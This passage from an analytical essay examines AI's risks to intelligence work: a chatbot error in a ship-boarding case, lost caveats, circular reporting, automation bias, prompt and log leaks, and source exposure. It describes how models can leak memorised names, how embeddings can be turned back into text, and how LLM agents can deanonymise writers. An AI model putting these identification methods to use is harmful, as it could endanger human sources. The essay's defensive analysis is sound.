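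At least two reviews took place. The analyst read the chatbot's answer and, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, did not detect that it was false. The officials caught the error later. The published accounts do not mention anyone checking the report in between, although someone may have. The analyst had a plausible answer to read, while the officials went back to the underlying material. The officials also had an unusually good reason to check, because they were about to send armed people onto a Chinese vessel. Nobody has as strong a reason to check a false report that only affects a paragraph in a morning briefing.

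The public knows about this error because someone caught it. Supporters of fast adoption can fairly say that the system worked, but this case can't show how many other errors got through. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, without giving a number or an example.

The US government has not confirmed the episode. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Pentagon official later told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to rigorous verification of all intelligence, but declined to discuss particular reports or plans (*EEUU defiende su "verificación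 rigurosa" de Inteligencia*, 2026). China had not commented by then.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Nobody has published the analyst's question, the chatbot's answer or the intelligence behind them, so it is hard to identify the type of error. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination, and it may have been one. But a manifest can also list equipment that has both civilian and nuclear uses, and a model could assume the wrong use. It could also misread a translated product name. Or an intercept may have contained a suspicion that the report then stated as fact. An agency would need a different remedy for each type of error.

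There are few common rules for checking AI output. Schuler notes that the Pentagon has principles requiring its AI systems to be traceable and its staff to exercise judgement, but that CNN found no single standard for verifying what AI produces. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, citing the same CNN report, adds that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification, after which any of them could produce a document that looks like a finished intelligence report.

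### How a draft goes wrong

A draft can mislead in several ways besides inventing facts. The table traces six kinds of error through the gas case, assuming the official spoke of a decision to "reduce" exports. The right-hand column shows the result after a second person or model has summarised the first summary.

| Error | In the first summary | In a summary of that summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The official attended the cabinet meeting | An eyewitness confirms the decision |
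| Omission | The pipeline maintenance schedule is missing | The cut has only a political explanation |
| Mistranslation | "Reduce" becomes "cut off" | The neighbour faces a winter without gas |
| Lost caveat | "His minister told him" disappears | The cabinet has decided |
| Altered probability word | "Probably" becomes "is expected to" | The government will cut exports |
| Agreement with the user | Asked how the government will use gas as a weapon, the model lists only evidence of pressure | Reporting consistently points to pressure |

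A reviewer can catch the invented eyewitness, the mistranslation and the lost caveat by comparing the first summary with the original cable, but not by comparing the second summary with the first. The second summary cites the first, which does contain the false statement, so checking the citation reveals no error. The reviewer has to check the cable itself, which the second reader may never have seen or may not be allowed to open.

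Omissions in an AI summary are hard for a reviewer to catch. Checking each sentence against its source cannot reveal a document that the summary never cites. To find one, the reviewer has to search the files again, which uses up much of the time the summary saved.

Lost caveats are probably the most common of these errors, and there is good evidence of them in summaries of scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts, looking for changes such as "the treatment worked in these patients" becoming "the treatment works". The worst models overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, and most did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Model summaries were nearly five times as likely as those by human experts to contain broad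 generalisations. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the words the tested models dropped, about who was studied and when, qualify a finding in the same way that "an official with indirect access" qualifies a claim in an intelligence report.

Repeated summarising also loses caveats, even when each round is fairly careful. If each round keeps a given caveat 80 per cent of the time, the chance that it survives three rounds is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

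People interpreted probability words differently long before AI. In 1951 an American estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, the CIA official in charge of such estimates, meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Directive 203 is meant to prevent this by assigning probability ranges to fixed terms. But a language model produces wording that is likely in context, so it can replace "will probably" with "is expected to", a natural substitute in ordinary prose. The directive assigns no range to "is expected to", so the next reader has to guess the probability.

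Translation errors build up in a similar way. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Amr Mohamed and colleagues had models repeatedly translate texts out of English and back. Distortion accumulated with each round and depended on the languages in the chain. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the output reduced it. An intercept that is translated, summarized and written into a briefing note goes through fewer steps, but nobody along the way is likely to check the original recording.

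The last row of the table covers agreement with the user, which starts with the analyst's own question. In a February 2026 Princeton paper, reported by Defense One (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths tested this effect by asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. People usually test such a rule by looking for examples that fit their first guess. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply such examples, which left people more confident but no closer to the rule. People who instead saw examples drawn at random from everything the rule allowed were about five times as likely to discover it. The danger for an analyst is that every sentence in the reply may be true and properly referenced, while the choice of evidence is biased in the direction set by her question.

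### The ship story as a chain of summaries

Coverage of the Chinese ship shows how fast details change in retelling. Several outlets summarised CNN's story within four days, and the differences are easy to trace because part of the original text is public.

| Detail | In CNN's text | In a later version |
|---|---|---|
| Who found out that AI was involved | Officials looking into an analyst's report | A special operations analyst (The Jerusalem Post) |
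| Who described the planes in the air | One of the two sources on the boarding party, and one other person | Two further sources (The Jerusalem Post) |
| Who misidentified the cargo | The chatbot | The analyst, in the summary line above a text that blames the chatbot (The Straits Times) |
| What the chatbot did | Identified the material inaccurately | Made up a conclusion (The Maritime Executive) |

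*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) appeared in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Feng writes that CNN's "sources" called the intelligence entirely false, but CNN attributed the phrase to one person.

These changes all sound plausible, and none looks dishonest. The Jerusalem Post's version of the discovery is the most instructive because it presents the person who made the mistake as the person who found it. Someone relying on that article to judge whether analysts catch AI errors would reach the wrong conclusion. Two of the other changes make the evidence look stronger than it was by adding people to it.

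People also drop caveats when they summarise, so a fair test of AI summaries has to compare them with human ones. An agency that can use AI to summarise anything in seconds will probably put more summaries between the source and the policymaker, and each one is another point where a caveat can be lost.

### What a 1 per cent error rate means for a long report

A low error rate per claim can still make at least one error likely in a long document. Suppose an assessment contains 200 factual claims, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 200 are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is about 87 per cent. The average number of errors is two.

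Human review helps, but it has to be very good. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, the chance that at least one survives is about 63 per cent. If she catches nine in ten, it is about 18 per cent. For the chance to fall to 5 per cent, no more than about one claim in 3,900 could be wrong after review.

Errors are rarely independent, though. A model that misreads one intercept may get ten related claims wrong. If the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong as a whole, the average is still two wrong claims per report, but only about 18 per cent of reports contain any. A spot check of a few reports would usually find no errors, and each report that did have errors would contain at least ten wrong claims.

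Most errors, such as a wrong date for a ministry's founding, also do little harm. In the ship report, however, one wrong claim was the main point of the document. A reviewer with an hour should spend most of it checking the two or three claims that would change the key judgement if they were false.

An error rate of 1 per cent a claim is roughly in line with the results of one test of AI summaries. The software company Vectara measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. In November 2025 it rebuilt its test around more than 7,700 articles, some over 20,000 words long. Several of the strongest models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, added something unsupported in more than 10 per cent of their summaries. If a summary contains about ten claims, that is roughly 1 per cent a claim. Vectara uses another model to score the summaries, which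 introduces some error, and its test does not count omissions.

Models did much worse when they had to find sources for their answers. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers, including sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent. The study tested free consumer assistants that searched the open web, so an agency's tool that works from a curated library should do better. Both sets of figures are also about a year old, and the technology changes quickly. They can still show that a reference beside a sentence is a poor reason to skip checking it.

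### Two reports that are really one

Intelligence officers have long guarded against wrong reports by waiting for a second report. This works only if the second report is independent of the first.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the ship carries nuclear components. The odds are 1 to 9. She then receives a report that is nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. She multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by nine again, to 9 to 1, so she should be 90 per cent sure.

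If the second report merely repeats the first, it would have appeared once the first existed, whether or not the claim was true. It therefore multiplies the odds by one, and she should stay at 50 per cent. If she doesn't realise it is a repeat, she will wrongly go to 90 per cent. If the second report adds new material but relies on some of the same intercepts, it might multiply the odds by three, giving 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

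This mistake, in which one claim comes back by a different route and looks like confirmation, is called circular reporting. It led the CIA to miscount its sources on Iraq's weapons. The ship coverage has the same structure. Schuler, AFP, ynet, Feng, The Jerusalem Post and The Maritime Executive all carried the story and rely on CNN. Europa Press obtained one new statement, which neither confirmed nor denied anything. A reader who has seen seven articles is still relying on four anonymous sources, and on only two for the detail about the aircraft.

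Retelling also hides the repetition. Two copies of a cable are easy to spot when their wording is identical, but a model's paraphrase no longer matches the original. Errors can also make a repeated report look independent. Anyone comparing The Jerusalem Post's account with CNN's might conclude from the different version of the discovery that the newspaper had its own source.

A shared model's blind spots can also produce false confirmation. Suppose three analysts in different agencies each give the same ship's manifest to a copy of the same model, and the three reports agree. The reports would usually count as independent because the analysts have never spoken to one another. But if the model confuses one kind of industrial equipment with another, it will probably do so all three times, so the agreement mostly shows that the model is consistent.

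Buying AI models from several suppliers protects against errors less than one might hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it appears, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

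Errors can also return through a slower loop, because an agency stores its finished reports and its retrieval software searches them. If the false report on the ship stayed in a database, a question next year about Chinese shipping and nuclear materials could bring it up, and the model would accurately cite it as an intelligence report even though its content is false. None of the accounts mentions whether the military withdrew it. To break the loop, agencies need to record which original material each stored report depends on. Software could then count the original sources instead of the reports, and agencies could correct every report that used the error. Directive 206 already calls for source descriptors, but it was written for people who cite other people, and the descriptor "intelligence report" doesn't show whether the report's own source was a chatbot.

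All of these errors can happen without an adversary trying to cause them and without a model that is pursuing ends of its own.

### How well people check a machine's work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students monitor the gauges in a simple flight simulator, with the correct information on screen throughout. Half of the students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid recommended something that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases.

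*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, comes closer to the situation of an analyst using a language model, though it used GPT-4, which is now outdated. The researchers gave business problems to 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. One problem, chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. About 84 per cent of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, and the figure was 19 percentage points lower for those using it. Among those using AI, consultants who had received brief training on the model did no better than those who had not. On other tasks, which suited the model, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results.

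The consultants were professionals with the evidence in front of them, working on a problem much like the gas case, where the numbers and a person's remark support different conclusions. Without being told, they could not recognize that the model was bad at this task, and an analyst cannot either.

People's reliance on AI advice seems to vary with their experience of AI, but not linearly. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 paper by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were somewhat reluctant to use its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. An agency that has just given new AI tools to every officer will have many who know only a little.

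The most relevant recent work is *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a January 2026 paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. It reports three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot available. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot gave right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it. Shaw and Nave call this effect "cognitive surrender".

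Defense One describes the finding as people relying on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". This overstates the result, since the participants had no way to know in advance which answers were faulty. The actual result is arguably more worrying, because an instruction to stop might help people who knowingly follow wrong answers, but these participants thought the answers they followed were right.

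On those figures, if the chatbot is right a fraction p of the time, it changes average accuracy by 25p − 15(1 − p) percentage points, which is a gain whenever p is above 37.5 per cent. Current models are far above that on most tasks, so using them will nearly always improve average accuracy. Intelligence failures, however, tend to come from unusual cases. The Defense One article also warns that AI tools may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them find rare exceptions.

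None of the people in these experiments was an intelligence analyst working on secret material. Analysts are trained to doubt sources, and their careers may suffer if they are wrong. They also work under deadlines and have far more to read than the laboratory volunteers did. The analyst in the ship case, a single example, behaved much as one would expect from the experiments.

In both the ship case and the experiments, people did badly when they began with the machine's answer and asked whether it looked right. The officials who stopped the boarding began with the evidence. An agency could build this into its process by having analysts write down a provisional judgement before opening the AI draft, or by giving reviewers the original intercepts first. There is not yet good evidence of how much this would help analysts, and it would slow down work that AI was meant to speed up.

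Readers of intelligence trust a report's format more than they should. They have learned over many years that a report with the right headings, reference numbers and source line has been worked on by several people. Software can now produce those features in a few seconds, so they no longer show that. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes a related argument about nuclear weapons, that AI anywhere in the system may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on.

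### Would people alone do better?

A common reply to these concerns is that people make mistakes too, and the same war provides an example. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran, killing an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People initially suspected AI because the US military was using it to select targets on a large scale. But the former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed humans. Sources cited by Air Force Times said Central Command had used Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school.

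The Decoder, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the two central failures were that people missed an intelligence analyst's note and that computer systems did not exchange information. The analyst was right, but the information did not reach those who needed it, whereas in the ship case a false statement reached everyone. Supporters of AI have in mind a tool that searches all the relevant files before a strike and finds the forgotten note. Their argument is fair, and the death toll gives it weight. It remains unclear whether anyone checked the target before the strike, which is also the question that matters for AI.

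Human analysts forecast better than their critics often assume. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, and where their probabilities were off, it was mostly because they were too cautious. AI drafts could undermine this accuracy if they make judgements sound firmer than the evidence allows.

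There is also evidence that people can use AI advice well. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people forecast real events. Some could consult a model instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and others a model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. Both groups were between 24 and 28 per cent more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that offered no forecasts, so the badly instructed model helped about as much as the good one. Perhaps the forecasters talked questions through with the model and took what was useful, whereas the Wharton puzzles had a single answer to copy. If so, this supports using AI to argue with an analyst more than to write her first draft.

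AI can also check drafts, including drafts by other models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper from OpenAI, describes a model trained to find faults in code. Where the code contained naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported faults that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone. An intelligence version could check whether the cited cable supports each sentence of the gas assessment. It could also search for evidence against the key judgement, and it would check the two-hundredth claim as thoroughly as the first. It should be a different model from the one that wrote the draft, though the two will still share some errors.

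The comparison that would settle the matter is between whole ways of working, and an agency could run it on old cases where the truth is now known. It would assign analysts at random to four groups, each with the same files and the same number of hours:

1. Analysts who work without AI.
2. Analysts who start from an AI draft and correct it.
3. Analysts who write their own draft and then have AI criticise it.
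4. Analysts who start from an AI draft, with a colleague who sees the original files but not the draft.

The organisers would plant every kind of error listed in the table above, including a missing document and a second report that only repeats the first. Graders would not know which group wrote each paper. They would count the errors that remained, check whether the stated probabilities matched what happened, and record whether the analyst found each error before or after the paper would have gone to a policymaker.

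The experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose analysts without AI miss 20 per cent of the planted errors and those who correct an AI draft miss 30 per cent. Each group would need roughly 290 planted errors for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, and somewhat more because one analyst's mistakes tend to be similar. Thirty or forty analysts per group, with ten errors each, would be about enough. The CIA gave itself two years to introduce its AI coworkers, so it has time to find out whether the second group does worse than the third.

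## Can human sources and collection methods stay hidden?

A hostile service's discovery of a source's name can't be reversed the way an error in an assessment can be corrected. Intelligence services have protected names by limiting how many people hold enough information to work one out. AI makes this harder because models are useful to analysts largely for combining scattered information, and using them leaves new copies of that information in prompts, logs, search indexes and drafts.

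### Secrets typed into outside tools

An officer who pastes text into a public chatbot sends it to a company's servers. Depending on the contract, the company may store it, let staff read it when they investigate abuse, or train later models on it.

The documented cases come from ordinary government offices. In the summer of 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Politico first reported the uploads in January 2026, citing four officials at the agency's parent department. The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated security warnings. Gottumukkala had special permission to use ChatGPT, which the department blocked for most staff. CISA said his use was short-term and limited.

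In two Australian cases, the material was more personal. In 2024 Victoria's information commissioner reported that a child protection worker had entered a family's details into ChatGPT while drafting a report for a court. Nearly 900 people in the same department, about 13 per cent of its staff, had visited the ChatGPT site in the second half of 2023. In March 2025 a contractor for a New South Wales agency that helps flood victims uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows. The state announced in October that up to 3,000 people might be affected.

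None of these people worked for an intelligence service or exposed a human source. Officers on a top secret network are also physically unable to paste from it into an internet browser, but they can describe a problem from memory. A case officer at home might ask a commercial chatbot how to reassure a nervous civil servant who has gambling debts and resents his minister. A filter that looks for classification markings would not stop this question, because it has none. Supporters of fast adoption can reasonably argue that a good approved tool improves security, because it removes much of the temptation to use an outside one.

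### Stored prompts and logs

An approved tool still keeps copies of what people type, and those copies can leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats.

A supplier cannot always keep a promise to delete data. In May 2025 an American judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to save new chats lasted until late September. The order exempted enterprise accounts and customers with a zero-retention contract, so the terms of an agency's contract matter a good deal.

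Some outsiders also doubt that AI companies can keep state hackers out. The *Financial Times* cited unspecified security reviews that found Anthropic and OpenAI vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed attacks, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. Anthropic replied that the RAND Corporation had made the assessments without access to its systems.

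### The breach of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers had broken into a system that American spy agencies use to analyse open-source intelligence. The Straits Times reprinted the report as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Very little of the story comes from anyone speaking for an agency.

| Statement | Who made it |
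|---|---|
| Critical capabilities were not disrupted | An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) |
| The breach exposed some unclassified information, and no classified material | Unnamed officials and other people |
| It affected the CIA, ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Unnamed people |
| The hackers used an AI hacking tool called Artex | Unnamed people |
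| Early signs, including the use of Artex, pointed to China | Two unnamed people, in November |
| Hackers tied to China were most likely responsible | Unnamed officials, in December |

The CIA declined to comment. Other outlets confirmed the breach through their own unnamed sources. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, cited one person who confirmed it and a second who said the disruption was over. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quoted someone who said no other systems were at risk. The summary line on Starks's article attributes the confirmation to the two agencies, although in the article itself it comes from an unnamed person.

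On 4 December, the *New York Times* reported that officials had become more confident in attributing the breach to China. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) notes that no affected agency had publicly said who was responsible, and that the severity of the breach was still unclear. A Chinese embassy spokesman accused unnamed parties of using cybersecurity issues "to smear China".

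The use of Artex alone is weak evidence of who was responsible. A Chinese engineer released the tool in July 2026 to help organisations defend their networks, and hackers adapted it. Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, explains that Artex has no AI model of its own and uses outside models to run AI agents, which typically try many known flaws that a target has not yet fixed. The developer withdrew the code in October, but the FBI says copies still circulate, so many people could have used it. Microsoft has linked it to Chinese state-aligned groups, which makes China a reasonable suspect. Officials may also have evidence they have not published. The security company SpyCloud gave the newspaper research based on a server that the hackers appeared to rent.

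None of these accounts names the system, so it is unclear whether it was OSIRIS, the CIA's open-source chatbot. They also don't mention stolen search histories, but if the hackers did reach any, the loss could be worse than "unclassified" suggests. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that analysts' searches give a good view of "U.S. intelligence priorities and blind spots". He added that open-source systems are hard to secure because they must stay connected to the public internet.

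In the gas case, a search history could endanger the source. Suppose the official tells his case officer on Wednesday that the cabinet has decided to cut exports. On Friday an analyst who has read the report asks an unclassified tool when the government last reduced gas exports, which compressor stations are due for maintenance, and who attends the energy minister's morning meetings. Her questions are only about public matters, but a hostile service that reads the log will see a sudden interest in a decision nobody has announced, and can draw up a list of everyone who knew about it by Friday. Prompts reveal more than ordinary search terms because people explain to a chatbot why they want to know.

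### Retrieval that crosses compartments

On a secret network, the main safeguard is the retrieval software's permission check. This check can fail if a passage has the wrong label or no label, or if an AI agent uses an account with wider access than the person who gave it the task has. An adversary may also trigger a leak through prompt injection.

A software bug can defeat confidentiality rules even when emails are labelled correctly. In February 2026 BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft's Copilot had for several weeks been summarising emails marked confidential, although customers had set rules to prevent it. The bug affected messages in users' own drafts and sent folders, and Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they were not already authorised to see.

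A search index needs the same protection as the reports it covers. It matches passages with questions using lists of numbers that look meaningless to a person, but John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal Almost As Much As Text* (2023) that software could often turn these numbers back into words. Their method recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages (roughly two dozen words) exactly. If an agency stores its cables in separate compartments but uses one index for all of them, anyone who obtains the index could recover text from every compartment.

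An AI tool can reveal that secret documents exist even when it correctly refuses to share them. If an analyst asks about taps on the energy ministry's telephones and the tool replies that she lacks access to the relevant documents, she learns that there are some. To prevent this, the tool has to give the same answer it would give if there were none. That protects the programme, but it can lead the analyst to believe that no evidence exists when it has only been withheld from her.

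### What a trained model retains

Once a model has been fine-tuned (trained further) on an agency's own reports, permission checks can no longer control access to what it learned from them. The amount of a particular report that someone could recover from the model's weights varies widely and has to be measured.

Some models can reproduce long texts from their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of a few books from a commercial model, but 10 per cent or less in most attempts. Famous books appear in training data many times, whereas a source report might appear once or twice, so experiments on small private datasets are a better guide to the risk.

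In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added invented people with invented personal details to medical and legal conversations. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on the result, then tried to recover the details of particular people. On the medical data, with only a person's name and 50 guesses, they found the right email address 15.9 per cent of the time and the right city 15.7 per cent of the time. With five guesses, the figures fell to 4.6 and 2.5 per cent. They found the right date of birth only 0.2 per cent of the time, even with 50 guesses.

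An email address often resembles its owner's name, so the model may have guessed some addresses correctly without having memorized them. The attack also requires the probabilities the model assigns to each possible word, which a chatbot's operator can withhold. However, a standard search method found the right city less than half as often as the new one, so older tests with reassuring results may have missed information the model had memorized. A security service with a staff list could also easily check 50 guesses against it.

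A model can memorize names in its training data even when its task doesn't require them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, used German hospital records, including 26,306 discharge summaries, to train models to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the records but not in the plans. To test whether a model had memorized a name, they gave it the text that came just before the name, plus the name's first letter. A small version of Meta's Llama, with about a billion weights, completed names correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards, though each total covered only 15 different names. In some larger models, fine-tuning reduced the number of correct completions.

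In this study, the number of times a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model output it. An agency therefore can't assume that a name is safe because duplicates were removed from the data or because it occurs in only one report.

The hospital test resembles a real danger. A hostile service with a redacted cable and access to a model trained on the original could prompt the model with the surrounding text to try to recover the blacked-out name. The experiments suggest that this would usually fail, but that is not safe enough for a source who could be executed, particularly since retrieval can give a model the same reports without training on them.

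### How a few details identify one person

A draft can expose a source without naming him. Suppose a ministry has 20,000 staff, and a draft reveals that the source attended a certain meeting, works in the capital and knows about a secret programme. If one in 20 staff attended the meeting, that leaves 1,000 people. If one in ten of those works in the capital, 100 remain. If one in 50 of those knows about the programme, about two people fit all three facts, few enough for a security service to follow day and night.

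This assumes that the facts are independent, which they seldom are in a real ministry. If the meeting was about the programme, half of the 400 people who know about it might have attended, and half of those might work in the capital, which leaves 100 people instead of two. A reports officer who multiplies fractions can therefore be badly wrong in either direction. The security service does not have to estimate, because it has the attendance list, the staff directory and the list of people cleared for the programme, and can look for names on all three.

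American investigators used the same method in 2017 to find out who had leaked a secret National Security Agency report to the press. According to an FBI affidavit, six people had printed the report, and only one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the news outlet from her work computer.

Everyday facts can be just as identifying. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postal code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. A rough calculation shows why. There are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date over 80 years, so in a postal area of 8,000 people, most combinations will belong to no one, and a resident will usually be the only person with theirs.

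Compartments normally keep such facts apart. Suppose one report describes the source as someone who attended the meeting, a second places him in the capital, and a third mentions his knowledge of the programme. Each report comes from a different compartment, and its editor has checked that the detail fits at least 400 people but hasn't seen the other two reports.

An analyst with access to all three then asks an AI tool to summarise the evidence. The tool retrieves the correct passages and writes a sentence about "a capital-based official who attended the meeting and has knowledge of the programme". Every permission check has worked, yet the new sentence is more dangerous than any of the passages it draws on. If the analyst pastes it into a paper for a wider audience, it may reach people with access to only one of the compartments, or none.

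Human analysts can also expose a source by combining details. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification in the United States, allows officials to classify a compilation when it reveals an association that the separate items do not. However, a person has to notice the association first. A careful analyst may hesitate before putting three descriptions of a source together, but a summarising tool is designed to combine details.

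An error in the summary can also harm somebody else. If a model wrongly places the gas official at the cabinet meeting, a security service that obtained the draft might suspect the people who were there instead of him, and arrest an innocent person.

### Identifying people from what they write

Until recently, investigators needed hours of skilled work to connect scattered details about one person. Lermen and colleagues tested how much of this work an AI agent could do. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, turned each user's posts into a profile, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly identified 226, or 67 per cent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

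These people had not tried to hide, so they were easier to find than a careful source would be. A second test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. These interviews are closer to a source report, where an editor removes the name but has to leave in some of what the person knows. Among 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves and could not be certain.

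A model may be able to identify a text's author without searching the web. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text with no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, and only the co-author who had helped to run the conference handled them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised the figure from 55 to 76 per cent. The highest possible score with the list was 84 per cent, because some reviewers were not on it.

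The results depend heavily on how much the person has published. In repeated tests on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 consistently recognised the users it rated most familiar. When it rated the user completely unfamiliar, it got only 0.4 per cent of comments right every time. An official who has never published anything is therefore fairly safe from this method, but a nuclear physicist, a diplomat with a newspaper column or an academic adviser is not. Deleting their old work would not protect them, because existing models have already learned from it.

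Besides a list of candidates, a security service would have each candidate's internal memos, which it could give to the model as samples. The experiment did not test this advantage. Even an unpublished official might be at risk if an intelligence service passed on his own words.

Rewording helps to hide who wrote a text. When Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase a set of private reviews to disguise their style, two models' accuracy at attributing them fell from about 41 per cent to 15 per cent. Reports officers have always reworded what sources say, and this is a good reason to continue. But rewording does not remove the clues in the content. In a small test on 34 research papers, a model could name one of a paper's authors 12 per cent of the time from five topic keywords alone, 53 per cent from the title and abstract, and 76 per cent from the full text. Each extra detail in a source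 report may help an analyst judge it, but may also help a security service find the source.

### How well the defences work

Four defences cover most of these routes, and each leaves a gap.

| Defence | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Prompts reaching an outside company, and most remote hacking | Insiders, and open-source work that needs the internet |
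| Permission checks at retrieval | Closed passages entering a prompt | Wrong labels, and dangerous combinations of permitted passages |
| No training on source reporting | Recovery of reports from a model's weights | Copies in prompts, indexes, drafts and logs |
| Short log retention | Theft of old prompts | Errors and betrayals that come to light late |

Isolation is already in use. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 on a network for American intelligence agencies with no connection to the internet. Microsoft said the model could read files but would not learn from them, so the arrangement combines two of the defences. It does little against an insider like Hanssen, who could have used a tool that answers questions across thousands of files to find secrets faster.

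Open-source systems cannot be isolated in the same way, but an agency can hide what it is searching for. It can download large collections, such as everything a ministry has published, and search them on its own machines. Outsiders then learn only that the agency copied the whole collection. This costs more, and the copies go out of date. Analysts could also send decoy searches, but both their subjects and their timing would have to be convincing.

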